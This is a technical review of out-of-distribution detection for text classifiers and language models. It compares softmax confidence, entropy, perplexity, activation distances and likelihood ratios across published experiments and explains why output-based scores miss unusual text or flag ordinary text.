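The method needs no extra training. You run a trained classifier on each example, record the largest probability it gives to any class, and treat a low value as a warning. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether this catches errors by comparing the values for right and wrong answers. They also tested whether it catches out-of-distribution examples by comparing the values on the classifier's own test set with those on a different dataset.

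"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" shows that a classifier's highest probability can be misleading when taken at face value. A classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, gave images of random noise an average confidence of 91%. Softmax exaggerates small leads between logits, so a classifier rarely spreads its probability evenly, even when the input is nonsense. The probability was still useful for ranking inputs, because real digits tended to get even higher values. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

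Their results on text varied a lot:

| Classifier trained on | Unusual text | AUROC | Mean confidence on unusual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Product reviews and critics' snippets | 0.94 | 63% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 | 65% |
| 6 Reuters news subjects | 2 other subjects | 0.92 | 72% |
| 40 Reuters news subjects | 12 other subjects | 0.95 | 47% |
| Parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | 0.80 | 81% |
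| Parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* | Weblogs | 0.61 | 93% |

The last column shows why no single threshold would work for every classifier. A confidence of 70% would be high for unusual text in the fourth row but very low for unusual text in the sixth.

In the last two rows, the classifier labels each word's part of speech, and the AUROC is for single words. This makes the task harder because many words in a tweet are as easy to label as those in a newspaper. Hendrycks and Gimpel also marked the weblogs as unusually close to the training data, so the 0.61 may reflect the choice of "unusual" text as much as the score.

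They tried a second score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the classifier's distribution from a uniform one, and found that its results closely tracked those of MSP. For $K$ labels this divergence is

$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{1/K} = \ln K - H(p)$$

so it ranks examples in exactly the reverse order of entropy. With two labels, MSP and entropy have to agree, because the larger probability determines the smaller one and entropy falls steadily as the larger one rises from 0.5 to 1. With more labels they can disagree, but there is little room for this while the labels are few.

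In one of their speech experiments, they added background noise to recordings, which barely affected a network's error rate at recognising speech sounds (29.7% clean, 30.4% noisy). MSP had an AUROC of only 0.68 for restaurant noise and 0.70 for car noise, and averaged 0.80 over eight kinds of noise and a set of Chinese recordings. The noisy recordings were unusual but not much harder to classify, so there was little reason for the network's confidence to drop.

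An additional network that used the classifier's internal representations averaged 0.97 on the same recordings. The comparison slightly favored this network, because Hendrycks and Gimpel had trained it on artificially distorted speech, though with different kinds of noise from those in the test recordings. Still, its activation-based score beat the baseline introduced in the same paper.

Later methods often kept MSP as the score but changed how it was computed or how the model was trained. Salehi and colleagues list nine notable OOD methods published between 2016 and 2021, and four of them use MSP. One is the original baseline, and another adjusts the temperature and slightly perturbs the input. The other two change the training, one by adding examples from an unrelated dataset and the other by adding a second task.

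### Background shift and semantic shift

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) treats one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as an estimate of the chance that none of the training labels is correct. But softmax probabilities sum to one over the known labels, which leaves no probability for "none of these". One minus MSP is therefore the chance that the top label is wrong, assuming that one of the labels is right. Even so, an input from an unknown class may well resemble several known classes a little, which would make its MSP low.

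In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He worked out when low confidence should reveal unfamiliar text. They divide the features of a text $x$ into semantic features $s$, which help determine the label, and background features $b$, which are independent of it. In a review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" or "book" is background, so a change from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking assistant is a semantic shift, because none of the assistant's labels fits it.

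A classifier estimates the probability of a label $y$ given the text. If the two kinds of features are independent once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y)\,p(s \mid y)\,p(b \mid y) \;=\; p(y)\,p(s \mid y)\,p(b) \;\propto\; p(y)\,p(s \mid y)$$

The factor $p(b)$ is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore does not depend on how unusual the background is. The surprisal of the whole text is $-\ln p(s) - \ln p(b)$, so it is sensitive to background shift, but ordinary variation in the background can hide a semantic shift.

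Arora and colleagues tested this on artificial data, for which they knew the best possible classifier and the exact density. When only the background features shifted, the classifier's confidence detected the shift no better than chance, however large the shift was. The best possible classifier gives those features a weight of zero, so better training could not have helped. When the semantic features shifted and made up 40 of the 200 features, confidence generally detected the shift better than the exact density did.

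They then compared the two approaches on real text. For MSP, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model from 2019, to classify the texts in one dataset, and for perplexity they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to predict the same texts. The models are similar in size, at 110 and 117 million parameters. The formula they print for perplexity is its inverse, the exponential of the mean log-probability, so low values indicate unusual text. Using the inverse doesn't change the AUROC as long as low values are treated as the sign of unusual text.

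Here are seven of their 14 main dataset pairs. In SNLI, MNLI and RTE, each example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first.

| Trained on | Unusual text | Shift | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | Yelp (reviews of businesses) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | Yelp | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
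| SNLI (based on image captions) | MNLI (several genres) | Background | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| MNLI | SNLI | Background | 0.757 | 0.561 |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| 5 categories of news | 36 other categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| 4 classes of Wikipedia article | 10 other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

Perplexity outperformed MSP on 11 of the 12 background pairs, all except MNLI and RTE. It also did better on all 20 pairs drawn from five genres of MNLI, such as fiction and telephone conversations, where MSP's AUROC never exceeded 0.60. These shifts were clear. For example, a simple word-count classifier trained on examples from both datasets separated SST-2 from Yelp with an AUROC of 0.998.

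Not all of this should count against MSP. The SST-2 classifier labeled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% on its own test data, so lower confidence would have been unwarranted. When a classifier trained on Yelp was tested on SST-2 sentences, its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 88.9%, and MSP detected those sentences with an AUROC of 0.859. Someone who wants to know when the classifier is likely to be wrong may not need to know that a review is about a restaurant. For shifts like this, Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the model to the new domain might be better than detecting the change.

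There is much less evidence on semantic shift. It comes from only two pairs, and the result for one depends on the measure. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the unusual Wikipedia articles, perplexity had fewer false alarms than MSP, although it still flagged 78% of the ordinary ones. In a separate test on news, MSP improved as the researchers moved more categories from the ordinary set to the unusual one, which fits the theory. But these few results from two datasets give little support for a general rule.

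Real classifiers also don't ignore the background completely. When Arora and colleagues used a larger RoBERTa to separate Yelp from IMDB reviews, MSP's detection performance rose sharply and nearly matched that of perplexity. They speculate that the larger model had learned some background features. If so, the cancellation describes an ideal classifier better than a large pretrained one.

Text length also complicates detection. IMDB reviews are a paragraph long, whereas SST-2 examples are a sentence or two. When Arora and colleagues used total log-probability instead of the average, the AUROC for detecting SST-2 against IMDB was close to zero because short texts have less total surprisal.

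Averaging fixed that problem, but length can also distort results in less obvious ways. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested a score based on a model's internal vectors on spam text messages. The score's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when he compared only messages of similar length. Length alone can't explain the perplexity results on film reviews, though. Perplexity detected SST-2 as unusual against IMDB (AUROC 0.969) and IMDB as unusual against SST-2 (0.979). If short texts always had higher perplexity, only SST-2, which has the shorter texts, would have stood out.

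Both scores did badly on most of the challenge datasets, which are designed to expose weaknesses in classifiers. In one of them, HANS, the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. Shared words often lead classifiers to predict confidently that it does follow, so MSP scored 0.550. Perplexity scored 0.983, probably because HANS sentences come from a few rigid templates and look nothing like those in MNLI.

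Perplexity's worst result was 0.045, on pairs in which the second sentence repeats the first with a word replaced by its opposite. GPT-2 can easily predict most of the second sentence because it is a copy. On questions of numerical reasoning, which also have a lot of overlap, perplexity scored 0.275 and MSP 0.758. Reversing the perplexity score would turn 0.045 into 0.955, but it would also turn the 0.983 on HANS into 0.017, so you would need to know in advance which kind of text to expect.

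### From a few labels to a whole vocabulary

Surprisal can be computed for a language model because the text itself contains the next token. A classifier reading a new film review has no counterpart to surprisal because the correct label is unknown, so only its confidence can be used to judge whether the review is unfamiliar.

A bigger difference from classification is that several answers can be right. A review labelled "positive" is not also "negative", but "The committee postponed the" could continue with "vote", "meeting", "hearing" or "decision". If there are ten equally likely continuations and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, its predicted distribution is exactly right, even though one minus MSP is 0.9 and the entropy is 2.3 nats. A ten-label classifier would produce the same values if it had no information about which label was correct.

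Averaging over a text does not remove the problem, because some kinds of text have more positions where several tokens could plausibly come next. Suppose that a model gives ten tokens equal probability at half the positions in an ordinary story and is certain of the next token at the rest. In an unfamiliar technical manual, only a quarter of the positions are uncertain, but the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens at each of them. The story has a mean entropy of 1.15 nats and the manual only 0.75. The mean of one minus MSP is 0.45 for the story and 0.24 for the manual. Both scores would rank the familiar story as the more unusual text.

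Hendrycks and Gimpel had a related problem with a speech recogniser that produced a sequence of sounds. At most moments it predicted a special blank symbol with high confidence, regardless of the recording, which hid the difference between normal and abnormal speech. After they removed the blank's logit before computing the softmax, MSP worked well. Text also has many near-certain tokens, such as the last piece of a long word, but there is no single vocabulary entry to remove.

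The argument that background features cancel does not carry over to language models either, because it assumes that the background is independent of the label. In next-token prediction the "labels" are the words of the text, and style and domain are among the best predictors of those words. A change from news to tweets can therefore change the whole next-token distribution, even if it makes no difference to a sentiment classifier. There are also no unseen labels in the original sense, since the vocabulary can spell out any text.

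The two terms are still useful for describing how datasets differ. But Arora and colleagues compared a classifier's confidence with the perplexity of a separate language model, so their result doesn't imply that, within a single language model, MSP is the better score for semantic shift and surprisal the better one for background shift.

### How the scores rank in recent work

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative recent comparison on text in *AP-OOD*. They left MSP out of the text experiments because they consider it a score for classifiers that does not apply to token sequences. They tested entropy, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, an activation score that measures how far a text's internal vectors lie from those of reference texts. The figures are AUROCs averaged over several unusual datasets.

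| Task | Entropy | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Translating English into French | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Predicting the next token | not tested | 0.78 | 0.68 |

For the first two tasks, entropy and perplexity come from the summary or translation the model writes, while the distance comes from the input. In the last row, both scores come from the text the model reads, which is closest to the situation of a chatbot's underlying model.

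Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows to the number of valid answers. An English sentence tightly constrains its French translation, but an article can have many good summaries, so a summariser's uncertainty reflects the number of options as well as any unfamiliarity. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why entropy and perplexity disagree so much on individual datasets. On passages from the Koran, entropy scored 0.86 and perplexity 0.72. On medical text, entropy was at chance level (0.51), while perplexity scored 0.73.

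Detection also depends on how far the unusual text is from the reference text. The summariser had been trained on BBC news articles. Entropy detected Reddit posts with an AUROC of 0.93, but articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with an AUROC of only 0.60. The tweets and weblogs of 2016 showed the same pattern.

The next-token prediction tests used Pythia-160M, a small model with public training data. Perplexity was almost perfect on tweets (0.99) and good on texts about Covid (0.90), but slightly worse than guessing on companies' annual reports (0.48). Such reports contain a lot of standard wording, which may make them easy to predict. Perplexity did better than Mahalanobis distance, the reverse of the result for summaries. This doesn't show that perplexity beats activation scores in general, since a method that Hofmann and colleagues trained on the model's internal vectors scored 0.87.

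Suresh and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to recognise OOD text, each from a single score. A score from a sparse autoencoder was a stronger indicator than entropy, especially on the less obvious examples. However, Saghir cites a 2025 benchmark, NLP-ADBench, in which no single method was best across all eight text datasets.

MSP is still tested on text classifiers, and it still has its old weakness. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to classify sentence pairs from MNLI, with the threshold set so that 95% of ordinary pairs passed. Of the pairs from SNLI, 95.6% also passed with MSP and 95.7% with entropy. Neither score did better than flagging 5% of texts at random, which would have let 95% through. On questions adapted from Wikipedia, about 83% passed with either score. The largest logit did almost the same as these scores on SNLI and worse on the Wikipedia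 questions, where 88% passed.

The rest of the evidence from Li and colleagues concerns images, where they describe MSP as still highly competitive. Whether it beats entropy depends on the kind of image. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, MSP missed fewer unusual images than entropy for most models when the images showed new kinds of object. Entropy did better for all 14 when the images showed textures such as stripes.

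Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who also studied only images, compared 22 scores on two tasks. MSP and similar probability scores were among the best at finding images the classifier had mislabelled. For detecting images from other datasets, most of the leading scores instead used logits or internal vectors. This agrees with the 2016 speech experiment, in which noise that caused few extra errors was hard to detect from confidence alone.

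## Why output scores miss unusual text and flag ordinary text

Output scores measure how hard a text is to predict, so detectors built on them can miss unusual text that is easy to predict and flag ordinary text that is hard to predict. These errors happen in at least six ways, and the known remedies usually need a second model or a sample of reference text.

### Uncertainty in the text itself

Suppose a newspaper prints a wedding announcement, and the model gives a thousand surnames equal probability for the groom. The surprisal of the name and the entropy just before it are then both 6.9 nats. Both values are correct, because nothing earlier in the text reveals the name. But a page of such announcements could score as more unusual than a page on a subject that barely appears in the training data.

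Researchers call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, whose flips can't be predicted with better than 50% accuracy however much data we have. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) splits the expected loss into the entropy of the true distribution, which is aleatoric, and the model's divergence from that distribution, which is epistemic. Someone looking for unfamiliar text wants to measure only the divergence. Surprisal mixes the two, and *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) points out that predictive entropy does too.

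In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with a Swedish lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", essentially one continuation is right, so a model that spreads its probability lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are fine. To separate the two cases in real text, they used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If LLaMA 7B was uncertain about a token and LLaMA 30B was nearly certain, they counted the uncertainty as epistemic. If both were uncertain, they counted it as aleatoric, although the larger model may have lacked knowledge too. In new Wikipedia articles, the epistemic cases tended to be dates, people and technical terms. Uncertainty about a name can therefore be of either kind, since a model could have learned a prime minister's name but not the groom's.

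They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two cases apart from the smaller model's hidden states alone. Its AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.54 for the best threshold on the smaller model's entropy. Without further training, the classifier scored 0.82 on code and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer sites.

This comparison makes entropy look worse than it is. Over all tokens, the two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so the researchers compared only tokens for which the smaller model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They also left out tokens on which the larger model was moderately certain. When they included these in a test with LLaMA 65B as the larger model, the classifier's accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%. Still, the result shows that hidden states contain information that entropy lacks about the kind of uncertainty.

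A second method needs no larger model. It completes a copy of the prompt with one of the model's own candidate tokens, places that copy before the original prompt, and checks whether the model repeats the token. Ahdritz and colleagues expected models to copy the token more readily when they lacked knowledge. The AUROC was 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, compared with 0.56 for entropy, but only 0.61 for LLaMA 30B. The method failed on the Pythia models, where the AUROC was 0.53 to 0.54.

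A model can look uncertain at the token level when it is only choosing between wordings of the same claim, such as "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" (*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, 2025). Semantic entropy deals with this by sampling several answers, grouping those that imply each other and computing the entropy over the groups. That works for answers to a question, but a detector reading a finished text has no answers to group. *Kernel Token Contradiction* instead accounts for how candidate tokens relate in meaning, which should help when the candidates are "big" and "large". It would probably help less with the groom's surname, because different surnames refer to different people.

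The textbook measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the prediction and the model's parameters, which is high when several models that fit the training data equally well disagree. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) reports that there is no practical way to estimate this for models of this size, and uses a variance-based approximation instead.

### Confident error on unfamiliar input

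Low entropy means the probability is concentrated, but it may be concentrated on the wrong token. Li and colleagues explain why this happens with classifiers. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns only features that distinguish them, and an aeroplane that has one of those features can get a confident label. In one of their tests, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced nearly the same internal features for dogs as for cats. The logits are computed from these features, and even a distance computed directly on the features detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

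A language model has to predict every word, so its training rewards many more distinctions than three labels do, but it can still be confidently wrong. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) tested small models on multiple-choice questions and found that they often gave each token of a wrong answer a probability above 0.999. Entropy was then below 0.001 bits whether the answer was right or wrong, and the calibrated threshold ended up near zero.

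The suggested remedy is to sample several answers. On one question whose correct answer was B, a model with 0.5 billion parameters answered D with an entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If D had a probability above 0.999, the chance of getting three other answers in five samples would be about one in 100 million. So the samples must have come from a flatter distribution than the one used for the entropy, perhaps because of a higher temperature. If so, part of the failure lies in how the entropy was computed.

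Surprisal can expose confident errors in text someone else wrote, but rarely in text the model writes itself, because the model mostly picks tokens it assigns a high probability.

### Summaries and translations of unfamiliar text

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested detectors on text that models wrote. They trained a summariser on BBC news articles and gave it articles from other news publishers, Reddit stories, forum discussions and chat dialogues. They computed perplexity on the summaries, so the results don't directly measure the perplexity of the articles.

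The other output scores were mean MSP, an energy score computed from the logits, and perplexity averaged over 5 or 10 runs with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. A separate model judged whether each summary followed from its article. The activation scores, computed from the average final-layer hidden state of either the article or the summary, were the distance to the nearest training examples, Mahalanobis distance, a relative version that subtracts the distance to general web text, and the output of a linear classifier trained to separate BBC text from general web text.

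| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Other news | Chats | Forums | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.851 | 0.800 | 0.909 |
| Mean MSP | 0.343 | 0.616 | 0.826 | 0.715 | 0.877 |
| Energy | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.981 | 0.899 | 0.960 |
| Perplexity, 5 dropout runs | 0.496 | 0.768 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.970 |
| Perplexity, 10 dropout runs | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.956 | 0.947 | 0.976 |
| Summary follows from article | 0.440 | 0.469 | 0.743 | 0.638 | 0.709 |
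| Article: nearest neighbours | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.944 |
| Article: Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.995 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| Article: relative Mahalanobis | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Article: classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Summary: nearest neighbours | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.968 | 0.926 | 0.948 |
| Summary: Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
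| Summary: relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Summary: classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Perplexity worked fairly well on Reddit stories and conversations, which look nothing like BBC articles. On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles it was worse than guessing, because their summaries tended to have lower perplexity than those of BBC articles. The summariser sometimes produced the sentence "All images are copyrighted" for these articles. A stock sentence like this may be easy to predict once it has begun, which could partly explain the low perplexity.

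The relative distance and the classifier had an advantage because they used general web text as an example of what unusual text might look like. Plain Mahalanobis distance didn't use that text, and it still scored 0.944 on the summaries for CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

The translation model turned English sentences into French. COMET and Prism are separate models that estimate the quality of a translation.

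| Unusual text | Perplexity | COMET | Prism | Input: Mahalanobis | Input: relative | Input: classifier | Output: Mahalanobis | Output: relative | Output: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 0.570 | 0.484 | 0.445 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.864 | 0.609 | 0.786 | 0.822 |
| News discussions, development set | 0.496 | 0.514 | 0.504 | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.904 | 0.733 | 0.858 | 0.860 |
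| News discussions, test set | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.505 | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.739 | 0.861 | 0.865 |
| Law | 0.392 | 0.435 | 0.459 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.355 | 0.507 |
| Medical | 0.363 | 0.543 | 0.565 | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.784 | 0.845 | 0.783 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.632 | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.838 | 0.939 | 0.942 |
| Computing | 0.343 | 0.619 | 0.604 | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.928 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.890 |
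| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.518 | 0.577 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.935 | 0.959 | 0.910 |
| Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.794 | 0.922 | 0.931 |

Perplexity ranged from 0.34 to 0.66. No score detected the legal text, and when the general web text used for comparison was changed, the scores on it from the relative distance and the classifier fell to between 0.26 and 0.29. But it isn't clear that a detector should have flagged the legal text, even though it came from a different source than the training data. The sample of training data contained 48.8% of its distinct words, a higher share than for any other test set, including held-out text from the training domain (45.4%). Its translations also scored highest on an automatic quality measure, at 0.78 compared with 0.67 for the held-out text.

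Perplexity was more useful for ranking outputs by quality, at least within the training domain. For summaries of BBC articles, its rank correlation with human ratings (Kendall's τ, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) was 0.256. The correlation fell to 0.186 for CNN and the *Daily Mail*, 0.081 for Reddit stories and 0.068 for chats, though each figure comes from only 100 summaries. For translations, it was 0.309 on held-out text and 0.222 on the Koran.

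The relative distance of the summaries, by contrast, had a correlation with quality of only 0.053 on BBC articles but 0.385 when the researchers pooled the four rated datasets. Perplexity's correlation on the pooled data was 0.300, and adding the two scores' percentile ranks gave a correlation of 0.415. Perplexity helps identify poor summaries among familiar articles, while the distance helps identify articles whose summaries tend to be poor.

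### Text that is too predictable

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. A run of 100 heads has a total surprisal of 10.5 nats, while a typical run with 90 heads and 10 tails has 32.5. A detector that flags high surprisal would therefore miss the run of 100 heads, even though that run suggests the coin has been swapped.

No single sequence is more probable than all heads, but it comes up fewer than three times in 100,000 runs. Each particular sequence with ten tails is far less probable, but there are 17 trillion of them, and together they account for 13% of all runs. The runs that actually occur have a mean surprisal close to the coin's entropy, which is 0.325 nats per toss. Information theorists call these sequences the typical set. A sequence $x_1, \dots, x_n$ belongs to it if

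$$\left|\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p(x_i) \;-\; H(p)\;\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. The run of heads has a mean of 0.105, so it misses by 0.22 nats.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues turned this definition into a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). Image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles had given higher probability to pictures of house numbers, so a detector needed to flag surprisal that was too low as well as too high. Their test compares the mean surprisal of a batch of inputs with the mean on the training data. They drew many batches from held-out ordinary data and set $\varepsilon$, the allowed distance between the two means, so that 99% of those batches stayed within it.

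The test needed fairly large batches. With a model trained on the animal and vehicle photographs, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number pictures and all batches of ten. It also failed whenever ordinary and unusual data had similar surprisal. One model trained on clothing pictures gave nearly the same range of surprisal values to clothing and letters, and the test flagged only about 1% of the letter batches, even with 25 pictures in each.

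Whether a detector flags repetitive text depends on what it compares the text's surprisal with. Excess surprise compares it with the model's own entropy at the same positions. If a text repeats itself, surprisal and entropy fall together, so the excess can stay near zero and the text looks normal. Comparing mean surprisal with that of reference texts, as Nalisnick and colleagues do, would flag the repetition. It would also flag licence notices and other ordinary boilerplate, unless the reference set contains enough of them to widen the accepted range.

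### Likelihood ratios

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed another remedy, comparing two models, in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. To show the problem, they trained a model on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on classes discovered later. The model's probabilities detected the new classes with an AUROC of only 0.626, because they depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which varies a lot between bacteria.

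They therefore trained a second model on the same data after replacing some letters at random, typically 10% to 20%. The replacements destroy specific patterns but leave general statistics mostly intact. The score is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \ln \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x)}{p_{\text{background}}(x)}$$

If both models capture the general statistics equally well, the effect of those statistics cancels in the ratio, and a low ratio means that the input lacks the patterns specific to the training data. The AUROC rose to 0.755 on DNA. With pictures of clothing as the ordinary data and handwritten digits as the unusual data, it rose from 0.089 to 0.994. The amount of noise was tuned on other unusual examples, so the method used some information about unusual data.

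Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, replaced the noisy model with an ordinary pretrained one. They fine-tuned a copy of it on the reference domain, then divided the pretrained model's probability for a text by the fine-tuned model's, so high values indicate unusual text. The results below are for Llama 2 7B, with newsgroup posts as the reference domain.

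| Unusual text | Probability alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |

The first two rows overstate the improvement. Zhang and colleagues used the probability of the whole text, which is nearly always higher for a single sentence than for a newsgroup post. Length may also have helped the ratio, because a long post has more tokens to which the retrained model can assign a higher probability than the original model does. Full film reviews are closer in length to newsgroup posts, so the last row is better evidence.

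The ratio also helps with the groom's surname. Let $r$ be the true distribution of the next token, $p$ the pretrained model's and $q$ the retrained model's. The expected difference in surprisal is

$$\sum_i r_i\,(-\ln q_i) - \sum_i r_i\,(-\ln p_i) \;=\; D(r\,\|\,q) - D(r\,\|\,p)$$

Subtracting the pretrained model's mean surprisal from the retrained model's cancels the entropy of the text itself, $H(r)$, because it appears in both terms. Suppose a model retrained on legal documents has a mean surprisal of 2.9 nats on a contract full of names and 2.6 on a recipe. By this score, the contract looks more unusual. If the pretrained model has 3.4 on the contract and 2.2 on the recipe, the differences are −0.5 and +0.4, which correctly rank the recipe as more unusual.

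Short questions contain little evidence for either score, so Zhang and colleagues let the retrained model answer first and then score the question and answer together. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, one model retrained on mathematics calculated the percentage of states that have them and answered 30. An answer this odd provides more evidence for the ratio than the question alone does.

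A likelihood ratio between two models shows only whether text fits the reference domain better than the background. This suits a company that has retrained a model on its own documents. Someone with only a general-purpose model has no obvious second model to compare it with, and whichever one they choose determines what counts as unusual.

### Dilution

A few odd tokens can have little effect on a text's average surprise. If a text of 200 tokens has 20 with a surprise of 10 nats and 180 with a surprise of 3 nats, its mean is 3.7. Suppose the means of ordinary texts are normally distributed around 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 8% of them would then score above 3.7, so a threshold low enough to catch this text would also produce many false alarms. In a text of 2,000 tokens, the same 20 odd tokens would raise the mean only to 3.07.

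Predictable text can hide odd text by lowering the average surprise. If 45% of the tokens are odd and average 6 nats, and the rest are boilerplate at 0.5 nats, the mean is about 3.0 nats. If ordinary text has a similar mean, even a test that flags both high and low averages will miss the odd tokens. Sliding windows and top-fraction averages help if the odd tokens are concentrated enough.

An odd token can also change the surprisal of the tokens around it. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo et al., 2026) compared pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", and measured how much of the difference in perplexity came from the words that decide which version is right. These words accounted for at most half of the difference in the tests of grammar and of which nouns can perform an action. When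 a single real word was placed among meaningless words, so that context could not matter, it accounted for most of the difference. This spread of surprisal to other tokens slightly offsets dilution, because later tokens add to the evidence, but the tokens with the highest surprisal don't always show where the problem is.

### Length, tokenisation and word frequency

Dividing total surprisal by the number of tokens removes the most obvious effect of length, but short texts still have noisier averages. Suppose that token surprisals are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 nats. The mean then has a standard deviation of 0.67 nats in texts of 20 tokens and 0.13 nats in texts of 500. A threshold 1 nat above the average would flag roughly 7% of the ordinary short texts and almost none of the long ones. Short texts also have a larger share of their tokens near the beginning, where there is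 little context to predict from. Separate thresholds for different lengths are a simple remedy if there is enough reference text of each length.

Tokenization can make difficult text look easy. For example, a 100-character English sentence might have 20 tokens averaging 3 nats each, while a sentence of the same length in a language for which the tokenizer has few whole words might have 50 tokens averaging 2 nats. The second average is lower because the later pieces of a word are often easy to guess from the earlier ones. The English sentence therefore looks harder per token, even though it has only 0.6 nats per character and the other has 1.0. Nats per character or per byte are a better basis for comparing languages, although languages also differ in how much they express in a character.

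Rare words usually have a higher surprisal than common ones, even where they belong. This may be partly because of how models favour common words. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight models and found that each had between 4 and 38 dimensions in its last layer with extreme values on most inputs. In Pythia-12B, setting 36 of the 5,120 dimensions to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When the researchers kept only those 36 dimensions, the model predicted "the" for about 30% of the inputs. Five of the eight models showed this pattern clearly.

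Favouring common words is sensible for most text, and the other dimensions can outweigh this preference when a rare word fits. The experiment concerned the models' top predictions, so it doesn't show how much the preference raises the surprisal of rare words. If word frequency is a problem, one can subtract each token's surprisal under a simple word-count model from its surprisal under the language model. This is a likelihood ratio with the word-count model as the background. If "gneiss" makes up one in ten million words, its surprisal from frequency alone is 16.1 nats. If the language model gives it a probability of 1% in a geology article, its surprisal there is 4.6 nats, which is high for a single token but 11.5 nats lower than its frequency would suggest.

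### Calibration after instruction tuning

Pretraining rewards a model for matching how often each token follows a given context. Ahdritz and colleagues describe pretrained models as remarkably well calibrated when answering questions. Instruction tuning rewards a model for giving the kinds of answers developers want, which can concentrate probability on a few phrasings even where many would do. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found that tuning lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text. They did not test detectors, so it is unclear how much detection suffers.

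A threshold chosen on the base model will need adjusting after tuning, because typical scores shift. Tuning can also change the order of the scores, which no single new threshold can correct for. At the earlier position with one likely token and 400 possible names, the entropy was 3.07 nats, compared with 0.69 where two tokens were equally likely. If tuning sharpened both distributions as much as a temperature of 0.5 does, the first would drop to 0.02 while the second stayed at 0.69, reversing their order. Real tuning does not change the temperature uniformly, so this example is a simplification.

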